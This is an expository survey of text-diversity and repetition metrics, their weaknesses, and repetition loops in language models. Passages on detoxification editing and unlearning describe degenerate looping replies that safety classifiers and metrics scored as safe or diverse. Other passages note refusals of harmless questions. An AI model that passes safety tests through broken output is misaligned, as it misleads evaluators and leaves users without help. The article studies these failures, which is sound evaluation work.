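The *Mirostat* study by Basu, Varshney and colleagues named both failures. In the "boredom trap", perplexity drops as the text gets longer and the model repeats itself more. In the "confusion trap", perplexity climbs and the text loses coherence. Their decoding method avoids both with a feedback loop. The user sets a target for the average surprise per token (the cross-entropy, in bits). After each token, the method compares the actual surprise with the target and adjusts the number of candidates for the next token.

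They used this control to generate 300-token texts with average surprise of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits, and generated matching texts with nucleus sampling. Forty-three participants rated the texts for fluency, coherence and overall quality. Texts at 3 bits, a perplexity of 8, got the highest ratings on all three. Texts with the same surprise got similar ratings under both methods, so the level of surprise seems to have mattered more than the method.

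Cross-entropy differs from distinct-n and text entropy, but the same study connects them. Basu and colleagues measured repetition as the percentage of n-grams that are not distinct, or 100 × (1 − distinct-n). For short n-grams, this percentage fell almost linearly as cross-entropy rose, regardless of the sampling method. So if quality peaks at a middle level of cross-entropy for a given model, it should also peak at a middle level of distinct-n.

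The evidence for a peak is good, but its exact position is uncertain. Basu and colleagues used a single prompt for their ratings, and Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues averaged 100 continuations into about 20 points. The peak also need not match the level of surprise in human text. In an example from the *Mirostat* study, a human passage averaged about 5.3 bits of surprise, well above the 3 bits that raters liked best in machine text. A likely reason is that the surprise in human writing comes from information, while a small model's surprise at the same level comes from mistakes.

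### Measuring quality and diversity together

Human ratings can miss a lack of variety, because a rater who sees one sentence can't tell that the model writes almost nothing else. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, therefore asked how well an ideal classifier could separate a model's sentences from human ones. Their ideal score is twice the lowest possible error rate:

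$$L^* = 2 \inf_f \mathbb{P}\big[f(x,y) \neq z\big]$$

Here *x* is the context, *y* is the sentence, *z* records whether a human or the model wrote it, and *f* is a classifier. If human and model sentences are indistinguishable, the classifier is wrong half the time and the score is 1. If the classifier is always right, the score is 0.

Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the ideal classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence: its probability under the model and its probability in human writing. The first comes from the model. They estimated the second by asking 20 crowdworkers how typical the sentence was. The resulting score is called HUSE. Running the classifier on the human ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q, and the diversity score follows from the difference:

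$$\text{HUSE-D} = 1 + \text{HUSE} - \text{HUSE-Q}$$

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news as headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Summarising news as headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Casual conversation | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Casual conversation | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Ending a short story | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

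Lowering the temperature made the headlines look far more human but also far less varied. At 0.7, the model almost never chose an unusual wording such as "front office" for a football team's management. HUSE counts this as a serious loss, but someone who wants one headline gets a better one at the lower temperature. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only quality. The story model shows the opposite problem, since its diversity was close to human while readers could easily tell that its endings were machine-made. (The quality score reflects how typical a sentence sounds, so it would not penalise a plausible headline that is false.)

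### What the peak means for measurement

Because of this peak, a higher entropy or diversity score can mean either better or worse text. Holtzman and colleagues found that switching from top-k sampling at temperature 0.7 to nucleus sampling increased diversity, lowering self-BLEU from 0.44 to 0.32, and brought perplexity closer to the human level, from 8.9 points below it to 0.75 points above. Switching from nucleus to pure sampling increased diversity again, lowering self-BLEU to 0.28, but made the text worse, with perplexity 10.4 points above the human level.

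More diversity is therefore better only while text is too repetitive. It is more defensible to measure how far a diversity statistic is from its value for good text, and to treat a deviation in either direction as a warning.

The good text used for comparison has to answer the same kind of prompt, because tables and code naturally repeat more than stories do. Even then, matching statistics are only a partial check. In one example from Holtzman and colleagues, nucleus sampling continued a report about stranded whales by confusing the whales with birds, although the statistics of its outputs overall were close to those of human writing.

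### Loops in current models

The GPT-2 models that people rated in these studies had between 117 and 774 million parameters, and none had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a raw model on requests and answers to turn it into an assistant. This training reduces repetition considerably. Li, Lan and colleagues found that 48% of the bigrams in text from the untuned Llama-2-7B were repeats, and that tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset reduced this to 15%. The effect depended on the data, and adding more repetitive examples built from Wikipedia raised the figure to 42%.

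Instruction-tuned models now loop mainly under particular conditions, such as missing chat formatting or requests for structured output. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs from models run without the usual chat markers. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at the models' recommended settings. Prose prompts led to loops in 0% and 7% of outputs, respectively, while requests for tables, lists or data files led to loops in 21% and 16%.

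Models can also fall into repetition when writing long factual lists. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked the smallest of four Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations. In one answer, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans".

Chen and Wang also found that nucleus sampling, which was introduced to stop loops, can make them permanent. If the model gives the next token of the loop a probability of at least 0.9 at every position, a threshold of 0.9 removes every alternative and the loop can't end. They fed eleven open models text that repeated up to 200 times. By the end, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, were in loops that couldn't end, compared with none under pure sampling.

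Reasoning models have made the problem prominent again, because they write long chains of steps before answering. In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues collected 700 arithmetic problems and puzzles that tend to provoke loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two closed models from 2025, looped on about 5% with their reasoning modes on, and neither looped on a set of competition mathematics problems.

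In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue that such loops come from imperfect learning. Under greedy decoding, a small model looped in 30% of its answers to competition problems, while the larger model it had learned from looped in 4%. They reproduced one possible cause in an artificial path-finding task. In the training examples, the right step has a probability of 0.7 and starting over has a probability of 0.3. A model that hasn't learned which of five paths is right splits the 0.7 evenly among them, at 0.14 each. Starting over, at 0.3, is then the most probable step, so greedy decoding keeps choosing it.

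Raising the temperature increases entropy and breaks this loop, but it doesn't teach the model the right path, so much of the underlying error remains. In a version of the task whose examples also included exploration of wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal 72% of the time, while the perfect learner nearly always reached it.

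Loops also show why it matters whether a metric rewards high or low values. Duan and colleagues found that predictive entropy drops towards zero when a loop begins. Perplexity falls as well, and Yao and colleagues used their diversity score to guard against this weakness. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) observed that looping text from Pythia-6.9B, a model without instruction tuning, had "surprisingly low standalone perplexity values". They concluded that perplexity alone can't detect degeneration.

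Some loops are hard to detect by counting repeated words. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models often repeat the same ideas in different words before they start repeating exact text. Lazaridis and colleagues describe a similar failure in the larger Gemma 4 models, which can generate thousands of tokens rephrasing their doubts about a fact they can't recall. Since distinct-n and text entropy measure variety in wording, they could stay fairly high while the model makes no progress.

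Suppressing repetition can also make text worse, because useful text needs some repetition. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong penalty on repeated tokens to one Gemma 4 model, it produced made-up programming commands instead of repeating the correct one. Its refusals changed from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". Chen and Wang found that a widely used penalty on repeated phrases lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of the internal features of Qwen models, found that endless loops and normal repetition activate the same features, which may explain why the two are hard to separate.

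The best sampling settings also differ between current models. Chen and Wang replaced the default settings with pure sampling at temperature 1 and counted how many of the requested items each model produced in its structured output. For Qwen3-4B, the share of duplicate items fell from 28% to 19%, and the model produced 40% of the requested items, up from 34%. For Llama-3.1-8B, duplicates fell further, from 23% to 9%, but the model produced 47% of the requested items, down from 66%.

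## When do the statistics catch a real loss of usefulness?

Repetition scores are most useful when a safety intervention has broken a model's writing and the safety test has counted the broken text as a success. Tests make this mistake because most of them measure only harm. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), for example, the model judge must label a reply safe if it refuses, redirects, warns, or "provides only benign or non-actionable information". A reply that repeats one word fifty times fits that last description, so the study runs a second check for gibberish, which includes repeated phrases and broken syntax. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) solves the same problem by giving its judge a separate "gibberish" label.

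### Loops that pass as safe replies

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, studied what happens without such a check. They use the term "pseudo-detoxification" when an edited model consistently gives replies classed as safe only because its writing has broken down. In their example, an attack prompt asks for a step-by-step plan to hack a cash machine. A safety classifier typically passes both the apology and refusal that a properly edited model would give and a broken model's reply of "Car. Car. Car. Car".

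They edited six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using DINM, the single-layer method from the SafeEdit study, and FT-M, which fine-tunes a model on attack prompts paired with safe replies. They tested 50 attacks from SafeEdit. To vary the strength of the edit, they used five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and between 1 and 15 training steps. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the replies were safe.

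A separate detector checks for loops. It splits a reply into tokens and flags the reply if a single token dominates, if repeated n-grams of several lengths cover much of the text, or if nearly identical tokens keep recurring at the end. The first rule catches "Car. Car. Car." The n-gram rule catches repeated sentences, which can escape the first rule because no single word dominates them. The last rule is for replies that start well and end in a loop. Dong and colleagues made the detector conservative so that it would ignore ordinary repetition.

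With DINM at a learning rate of 0.0005 and 10 steps, unsafe replies largely disappeared, but the output of most models became severely repetitive. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repeated text. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable degeneration, and its output also degenerated when the researchers edited the model with FT-M.

Weaker edits showed the same trade-off more gradually. In DINM edits of Mistral-7B at low learning rates, each added step tended to remove some unsafe replies and add some repetitive ones, until both levelled off. High learning rates removed nearly all the unsafe replies but made the text highly repetitive. Anyone who tuned the edit by its safety score alone would therefore move towards the settings that break the model.

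Dong and colleagues therefore replaced the share of safe replies with the number of failures, which includes both unsafe and repetitive replies. Suppose a strong edit leaves 2 unsafe and 45 repetitive replies out of 50, while a milder edit leaves 8 unsafe and 3 repetitive. The strong edit has a higher share of safe replies (96% against 84%) but far more failures (47 against 11). Using the new count, they changed their settings for Mistral-7B with DINM to 2 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, a fifth of the steps and a tenth of the learning rate that had filled its output with repetition.

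The total number of failures is less informative than separate counts of repetitive and unsafe replies. In another test, each model was edited against ten attacks in a row, and failures were counted after every edit. Failures fell steadily only for Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive, while Ministral-8B wrote normally but gave more unsafe replies. The total would rise in much the same way whether a model had stopped working or become more dangerous.

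All the test prompts were attacks, so the loops show only that the models failed to refuse properly. The evidence that ordinary users are affected too comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that DINM also caused loops on harmless requests. Human annotators agreed with the safety classifier on at least 95% of replies, but Dong and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2-7B because it degenerated least. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how people would label a loop.

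### Collapse on ordinary prompts

Loops also appear when people edit plain facts in a model. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits that replaced true facts with false ones, then gave the edited models the start of each sentence to complete. One model continued "Louis Bonaparte spoke the language" with "Dutch Dutch language Dutch language" and so on, with a repetition count of 183.

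They describe the count as the sum of repetitions for runs of one to four words. Their examples fit the formula

$$R = \sum_{n=1}^{4} (N_n - U_n)$$

where $N_n$ is the number of n-grams in the output and $U_n$ is the number of different ones. A 50-word output has 50 single words, 49 pairs, 48 triples and 47 runs of four, or 194 n-grams in all. The Dutch loop contains only two different words and three different runs of each longer length, which makes 11. Subtracting 11 from 194 gives 183.

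This output would probably have passed the main editing test. Park and colleagues count an edit as successful if the text includes the new answer and leaves out the old one, and the loop contains "Dutch" many times and no other language. As with the safety classifier, a test that checks for one property can pass a reply that is otherwise worthless.

In the same study, a high average count did coincide with a real loss of ability. Editing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FT-M raised the average from 11.1 to 128.9. The model's mean score on five tests of general ability, which covered common sense, trivia, predicting a missing word, exam questions and programming, fell from 49.9 to 16.6. But the size of the count was a poor guide to the size of the loss. EMMET, another editing method, raised the same model's count only to 29.3 and yet reduced its mean ability score to 7.4. (On Mistral-7B, EMMET barely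 changed the count at all, and the ability score still fell from 51.4 to 15.3.)

Detecting a collapse can also help researchers find its cause. A single edit with ROME, a method introduced by Meng and colleagues, can suddenly make a model repeat one word and lose its ability to do other tasks. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) investigated such edits in *Rebuilding ROME*. They identified them using the entropy of the words in ten generated texts and the size of the change to the weights. Some of the weight changes were far larger than the method's equations could explain, which led them to an error in ROME's published code. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the overall editing score was 80.2 with the corrected code, compared with 57.5 with the original.

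*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026), a paper on unlearning, reports a repetition score and two other measures of usefulness, which are accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and a win rate. The win rate is the percentage of direct comparisons in which a judge prefers the unlearned model's answer to the original model's, so 50 means no change. The paper's two benchmarks are TOFU, which has questions about invented authors, and RWKU, which has questions about real public figures. The table shows some of the results. Lower repetition scores mean more repetition.

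| Benchmark and model | Unlearning method | Repetition score | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None (original model) | 546 | 66.6 | 50.0 |
| | JensUn | 236 | 65.3 | 11.0 |
| | Direct preference optimisation | 533 | 64.3 | 38.5 |
| | WGA | 550 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| RWKU, Phi-3-Mini | None (original model) | 529 | 70.1 | 50.0 |
| | JensUn | 523 | 70.2 | 46.5 |
| | Negative preference optimisation | 543 | 68.1 | 33.5 |

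JensUn on TOFU is the best evidence for the repetition score. The model lost nearly nine out of ten comparisons, and its repetition score fell by more than half. Its exam accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, probably because multiple-choice questions don't require long answers.

A possible cause is the response JensUn trains the model to give. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, describes training the model to answer a forgotten question with "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. The model may have learned the repetition along with the refusal and carried it over to other questions. This didn't happen on RWKU, where the same method left both the repetition score and the win rate close to the original model's.

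Yüce and colleagues treat a drop of more than 5% in the repetition score as serious damage. On TOFU, only JensUn has a drop that large. On RWKU, none of the eight methods does, although five have win rates below 45, which Yüce and colleagues also consider serious damage. Negative preference optimisation has the highest repetition score on RWKU but the lowest win rate.

### Why the score works as a floor

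The harmonic mean that Yuan and colleagues use for Model Utility shows why low values of a repetition measure are informative and high values are not. If the five other measures all equal $u$ and the normalised token entropy is $e$, then

$$\text{Model Utility} = \frac{6}{5/u + 1/e}$$

Suppose the five measures are all 0.6. The result then depends on token entropy as follows.

| Token entropy | $1/e$ | Model Utility |
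|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.639 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.643 |

When token entropy falls to 0.1, its term is larger than the other five terms together, so the collapse halves the result. Between 0.95 and 1, where working models tend to score, entropy barely affects the result. The formula also keeps Model Utility below six times the token entropy, however good the other measures are.

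Yuan and colleagues added token entropy because a repetitive answer had received a perfect word-overlap score. When asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, an unlearned model correctly placed it in Paris and then wrote "work" over and over. The answer scored 1 because it contained the entire reference answer, "Paris". Token entropy detects this repetition. An eight-word answer followed by 42 copies of "work" has a normalised entropy of 0.20, which would lower Model Utility from about 0.64 to 0.45 if the other measures stayed at 0.6.

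Token entropy added little, however, in the most extreme collapses. After one version of gradient ascent made a model forget 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, its answers about the remaining authors had a token entropy of 0.0087. Their word overlap with the correct answers was only 0.03, which was enough to show the damage.

The results for models that still worked show that token entropy distinguishes poorly between models at the top of its range. When nine methods each made a model forget 1% of the authors, token entropy on the remaining authors ranged only from 0.946 to 0.987, while the share of answers that the reference answer fully supported ranged from 0.31 to 0.95. The model with the highest token entropy had a share of 0.52.

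### When the alarm is valid

A bad repetition score is therefore a reason to look at the outputs, but a normal score means only that one kind of failure is probably absent. Dong and colleagues say they chose repetition because it is common after editing and easy to identify, and they note that degeneration takes other forms. A model that gives fluent wrong answers, or politely refuses everything, would not trigger their detector.

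The comparison also requires outputs of similar length. If the Dutch loop had stopped after 25 words, it would have contained 94 n-grams, 11 of them different, so its count would have been 83 instead of 183, even though the text would have been just as useless. Dividing by the number of n-grams reduces this problem, but very short texts still need a separate rule.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of methods that put a model's internal activations into words, gives such a rule. The rule flags an output if it has at least eight four-token runs, which takes 11 tokens, and at least half of those runs are repeats. The minimum prevents false alarms on short texts, but it also means the rule misses short loops. "Car. Car. Car. Car" would not be flagged because it has only seven tokens, counting full stops, and therefore four runs. The study still includes short outputs in the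 total when it calculates the share of flagged texts, so an intervention that made replies much shorter could lower that share without improving the model.

Flagging each output separately can reveal a small number of complete failures that an average score might hide. If 95 replies have a repetition count of 11 and five have a count of 183, the average is 19.6, which a hundred slightly repetitive replies could also produce. Flagging gives a rate of 5% and identifies the five replies researchers need to read. The unmodified model's flag rate on the same prompts is the natural baseline, since some prompts lead to repetition even in a model that works normally.

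The same study has a second alarm for a failure that no score computed on a single output can detect. It groups outputs that are identical apart from capitalization and spacing, and flags all the outputs in a group if they came from at least two different inputs. This would catch the chatbot that gives every user the same well-written sentence. But the match has to be exact, so changing a single word in each answer would avoid the flag.

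## How can useless text score as well as a good answer?

"The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 1, the maximum, on both distinct-1 and normalised text entropy because its six words are all different. Plenty of useless text also repeats no words and so gets the same scores. The table lists some replies a chatbot might give when asked for the capital of Australia.

| Reply | Problem | Distinct-1 | Normalised text entropy |
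|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | None | 1 | 1 |
| Canberra of is the Australia capital | Scrambled | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | False | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is not Canberra | False | 1 | 1 |
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that | Refuses a harmless question | 1 | 1 |

The correct sentence would also keep its perfect scores if the chatbot gave it to someone who had asked how to boil an egg.

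### What the formulas leave out

Distinct-n and text entropy depend only on how often each n-gram occurs, not on which n-grams they are. Replacing every occurrence of a word with one not already in the text leaves both scores unchanged for n-grams of any length, whether the change introduces an error or corrects one. Neither formula uses the prompt, so a reply gets the same scores whatever the question was. When the scores are computed on single words, shuffling the words doesn't change them either.

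Word order affects the scores for pairs and longer n-grams, but scrambling a sentence often raises them, because ordinary writing reuses short phrases and scrambling breaks them up. "The capital of Australia is Canberra and the capital of France is Paris" contains 12 pairs of words, ten of them different, because "the capital" and "capital of" both occur twice. Its distinct-2 is 0.83. The scrambled version "Paris the of is capital and France Canberra of the Australia capital is" contains 12 different pairs and scores 1. Swapping Canberra and Paris in the original sentence makes both claims false but leaves distinct-n the same for every n.

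Longer n-grams are better at detecting repeated passages. A 200-word reply with 100 different words could be ordinary prose or a list of 100 different words printed twice. Distinct-1 is 0.5 in both cases, while distinct-4 is close to 1 for the prose and 0.51 for the repeated list.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes n-gram metrics as sensitive to the form of language rather than its meaning. Its extreme example is a model that assigns every token the same probability, which has high diversity and low quality. If such a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens writes 100 of them at random, there is an 86% chance that no token repeats and the output gets a perfect distinct-1 score. A hundred words of good English would almost never get a perfect score, because "the" alone would normally occur several times.

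Even sensible changes of wording can raise the scores without improving the answer. *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (2020) warns that counts of unique tokens may respond to random synonym swaps, which add no new meaning. A repair guide that calls the same part a valve, a tap and a stopcock would score higher on diversity but confuse its reader.

One way to expose these weaknesses is to corrupt good text and check whether a metric's score changes. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) builds such a test from short sentences about everyday situations. Some of its corrupted sentences are grammatical but make no sense, while others have their nouns and pronouns, or all their words, shuffled. Shuffling words within a sentence can't change distinct-1 or single-word entropy, so neither metric can detect it.

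### Fluent errors in real outputs

The same errors occur in the outputs of unlearned models. Yuan and colleagues asked one such model how many novels had been published by Yevgeny Grimkov, an invented author it should still have known about. The reference answer is "Yevgeny Grimkov has published nine novels till date". The model began with the same sentence but wrote "five" instead of "nine", which leaves both scores at 1. It then listed six titles, two of them repeats. The full 40-word output still has a normalised text entropy of 0.87, counted by words.

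In another example, Yuan and colleagues asked a model for a name it was supposed to forget, that of an invented author born in Kuwait City. The model gave a different name in a complete, natural sentence. They use this output to show why they also measure correctness, since their language-inference model labels it as contradicting the reference answer.

Refusals are easier to detect when researchers pool the responses. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a score that joins all of a model's outputs into one text and adds up distinct-1 to distinct-4, for a maximum of 4. A single copy of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" scores 4. But if a model gives that same refusal to 100 different questions, the pooled text has eight different words out of 800, and its distinct-1 falls to 0.01. Pooling wouldn't reveal a model that names the wrong capital for each of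 100 countries, because its answers would be as varied as the right ones.

### A nonsense string that scored 0.95

Yao, Xu and Liu took a high diversity score as a sign of informative and helpful output, but their study contains a clear counterexample. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 7B forget harmful answers, then tested it on 200 of the harmful prompts from the unlearning data. The share of harmful replies fell from 54% to 2%, and diversity rose from 0.355 to 0.953. On harmful prompts the model hadn't seen during unlearning, diversity rose from 0.358 to 0.955.

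Yao and colleagues print 14 of the model's replies to harmful prompts. Twelve contain a meaningless string of the form "textttextttext", and nine of those consist of nothing else. Yet by their description of the score, the model had become far more informative.

The high score probably comes from how the program divided the text into words. If it split the text at spaces, an unbroken string would count as one word. One distinct word out of one is a perfect score of 1, and an average over many such outputs would come close to 0.95. Counting letters or tokens instead would have given a very low score, because the string contains only three different letters and a language model's tokenizer would divide it into the same few tokens repeatedly.

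Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. Yao and colleagues made OPT-1.3B, a smaller model, forget a Harry Potter book, and it then continued passages from the book by repeating "Harry" with spaces in between. This output had a diversity of 0.007, or about one distinct word in 143, whereas repetition without spaces scored close to 1.

Llama 2's result in the Harry Potter experiment is harder to explain. Its printed replies were blank, and its diversity was also 0.007, although a blank reply normally contains no words to count. A program that splits text at each individual space would treat a long run of spaces as many identical empty words, which would explain all three results. This is a guess, because Yao and colleagues define the score only as the percentage of unique tokens.

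The released code for ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023) consists of a training script and a file of helper functions, which load the data and compute the training losses. Neither file calculates diversity, so the code doesn't show how it was measured. The instructions suggest asking the unlearned model a harmful question and looking at the reply. Anyone who did this with the Llama 2 model would probably have noticed at once that its replies were useless.

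Their perplexity check also missed the nonsense string. They marked perplexity as meaningless when more than 80% of the generated text was one repeated character, but this string repeats a group of letters, so they reported its perplexity as a normal result. The value rose only from 0.799 to 1.288. These must be logarithms, since perplexity can't be below 1. Both measures of output quality on harmful prompts therefore looked acceptable even though the text was useless.

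Yao and colleagues accepted nonsense in reply to harmful prompts, a point they repeat in the 2024 conference version of their paper. They judged usefulness on ordinary questions, using the reward and similarity scores in the next table, so it would be unfair to conclude that they mistook this model for a helpful one. The results are for Llama 2, and higher values are better in the last two columns.

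| Version of Llama 2 7B | Diversity on harmful prompts | Reward on normal prompts | Similarity to the original on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.355 | −3.338 | −0.421 |
| Fine-tuned on books | 0.394 | −2.936 | −0.436 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.953 | −4.252 | −0.689 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 0.240 | −3.438 | −1.319 |

The version with the highest diversity had the lowest reward. The two columns come from different prompts, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that treating diversity on harmful prompts as a sign of general usefulness would be misleading. The printed answers to ordinary questions suggest that unlearning did some damage, although Yao and colleagues describe the rewards afterward as similar to the original. Two of the six answers from the gradient-ascent model contain the same nonsense string, and a question about the best beer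 in the world produced lines of Python code.

The method in the last row also trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with answers to unrelated questions. When Yao and colleagues used it on OPT-1.3B, many of the printed replies to harmful prompts were blank, and one reply to a question about whom to steal money from was about the mass of the solar system. Diversity still rose from 0.787 to 0.832. They also trained OPT-1.3B to reply to harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it." That version scored 0.864 for diversity, almost the same as the 0.868 scored by a version trained on human preferences.

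### Where one word ends and the next begins

The nonsense string is an extreme case, but how text is split also affects ordinary comparisons. The table shows a looping output split by different rules, with capitalization ignored.

| Output | Splitting rule | Tokens | Different tokens | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car. Car. Car. Car | Words only, without punctuation | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Car. Car. Car. Car | Words and full stops as separate tokens | 7 | 2 | 0.29 |
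| Car. Car. Car. Car | At spaces | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Carcarcarcar | At spaces | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting at spaces doubles the first score because "car." with a full stop and "car" without one count as different words. For the refusal in the first table, distinct-1 falls from 1 to 0.9 if the program separates "I'm" into "I" and "'m", and "can't" into "can" and "'t", because "I" then occurs twice. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits at spaces could give a normal sentence in either language the same perfect score as "Carcarcarcar".

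*SAMark* (2026), a paper on hidden watermarks in generated text, still computes distinct-2 by converting outputs to lower case and splitting them at whitespace. It sets a metric to 0 when the output is too short to contain any n-grams of the required length. "Carcarcarcar" counts as one word, so its distinct-2 is 0, the worst possible value. The paper also reports the percentage of four-word runs that repeat an earlier run, and the string scores 0 on that too, which is the best possible value. The correct one-word answer "Canberra" gets the same two scores.

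Splitting text with a language model's own tokenizer would prevent an unbroken string from counting as one word. But tokenizers differ between model families, so the same text can get different scores with different tokenizers. Researchers comparing models need to use one splitting rule for all of them and report what it was.

### How length distorts comparisons

Distinct-n tends to fall as an answer gets longer, so it can put useful models at a disadvantage. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and training on human feedback make answers longer, and that tuned models may get lower n-gram scores just because their answers are longer, even when the content remains varied.

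Text entropy has the opposite bias, toward long answers, unless researchers divide it by its maximum. A 21-word answer that repeats no pair of adjacent words has 20 different bigrams and a bigram entropy of $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits. A 201-word answer with 200 different bigrams has 7.6 bits. Even if every pair in the longer answer occurred twice, it would still have 6.6 bits. A model that starts to ramble can therefore score higher while becoming more tiresome to read.

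The "fluency" score used in knowledge editing has this bias, which makes some of its results hard to interpret. In the SafeEdit tests by Wang and colleagues, an editing method called Ext-Sub lowered the fluency of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 6.66 to 4.14, the largest drop of any method they tried on that model. Yet the model's trivia score rose slightly, from 55.15 to 55.37, and its summary score rose from 22.29 to 23.55. The edited model may have started to repeat itself on the malicious prompts used for the fluency test, or it may have given shorter replies. A 19-word refusal without any repetition scores 4.11, with weights of 1/3 for bigrams and 2/3 for trigrams.

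### Expectation-Adjusted Distinct

The best-developed correction for distinct-n comes from Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. They showed that distinct-1 fell sharply as text got longer, even when they drew every word from the same distribution. They correct for this by dividing the number of different tokens by the number expected in random text of the same length.

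Suppose a program draws $N$ tokens at random from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely ones. The chance that a given token is missing from one draw is $(V-1)/V$, and the chance that it is missing from all of them is that fraction to the power of $N$. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that the token appears at least once, and multiplying by $V$ gives the expected number of different tokens. If the real text contains $m$ different tokens, the adjusted score is

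$$\text{EAD} = \frac{m}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{N}\right]}$$

The correction matters for large pools of replies. With the recommended vocabulary size of 30,522, a pool of 2,000 ten-word replies has 20,000 tokens and an expected count of about 14,700. Doubling the length of the replies gives 40,000 tokens but raises the expected count to only about 22,300. The divisor therefore doubles in Distinct-1 but grows only about one and a half times in the adjusted score.

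To test the adjusted score, Liu, Sabour and colleagues compared ten methods of training chatbots. Crowdworkers rated the diversity of 100 sets of 15 replies from each method. The adjusted score's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.62 on everyday conversations and 0.65 on film dialogue, compared with 0.42 and 0.62 for distinct-1. Its linear correlations were only 0.03 and 0.04 higher.

This is modest evidence for a better measure of diversity. Ten methods are few for a correlation, and their average replies to everyday conversations ranged only from 8 to 11 words, so we can learn little from the test about large differences in length. The instructions also told the raters not to count different words, because new words are harder to add to a longer sentence. The adjusted score rests on the same assumption, so the instructions may have pushed the ratings towards that score. Even so,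 one method had the third-highest rating for everyday conversations and the third-lowest adjusted score.

The raters judged lexical diversity (variety of vocabulary), not whether the replies were relevant or correct. Like distinct-1, the formula doesn't measure either quality. Replacing Canberra with Sydney or scrambling the sentence leaves $m$ and $N$ unchanged.

The correction also barely changes the score of a single answer, because 200 random draws from a vocabulary of 30,522 contain fewer than one repeat on average. The next table compares distinct-1, the adjusted score and two older corrections on a 20-word answer with 18 different words and a 200-word answer with 110. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) uses the two older corrections because text entropy depends on length. They are the corrected type-token ratio, $m/\sqrt{2N}$, and the Maas index, $(\ln N - \ln m)/(\ln N)^2$.

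| Score | 20 words, 18 different | 200 words, 110 different | More varied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.900 | 0.550 | Short |
| Expectation-Adjusted Distinct | 0.900 | 0.552 | Short |
| Corrected type-token ratio | 2.85 | 5.50 | Long |
| Maas index (lower is more varied) | 0.012 | 0.021 | Short |

The corrections disagree about which answer is more varied, so a study could reverse its conclusion by choosing a different one.

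Even for pools of replies, the adjusted score depends on the kind of text. Liu, Sabour and colleagues found that the score stayed steady across lengths for Reddit posts and film subtitles but fell for longer posts on Twitter, where a length limit encourages people to write densely. They advise against using the score in such cases to evaluate methods that tend to produce longer texts.

Comparing answers of the same length avoids the need for a formula. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) takes 800,000 stories written by two language models, groups them by word count, and divides each group into ten equal parts by diversity, so a new story's score is its rank among stories of the same length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of how French users choose between chatbot answers, instead computes the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens and averages the results, which makes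 the score depend less on total length.

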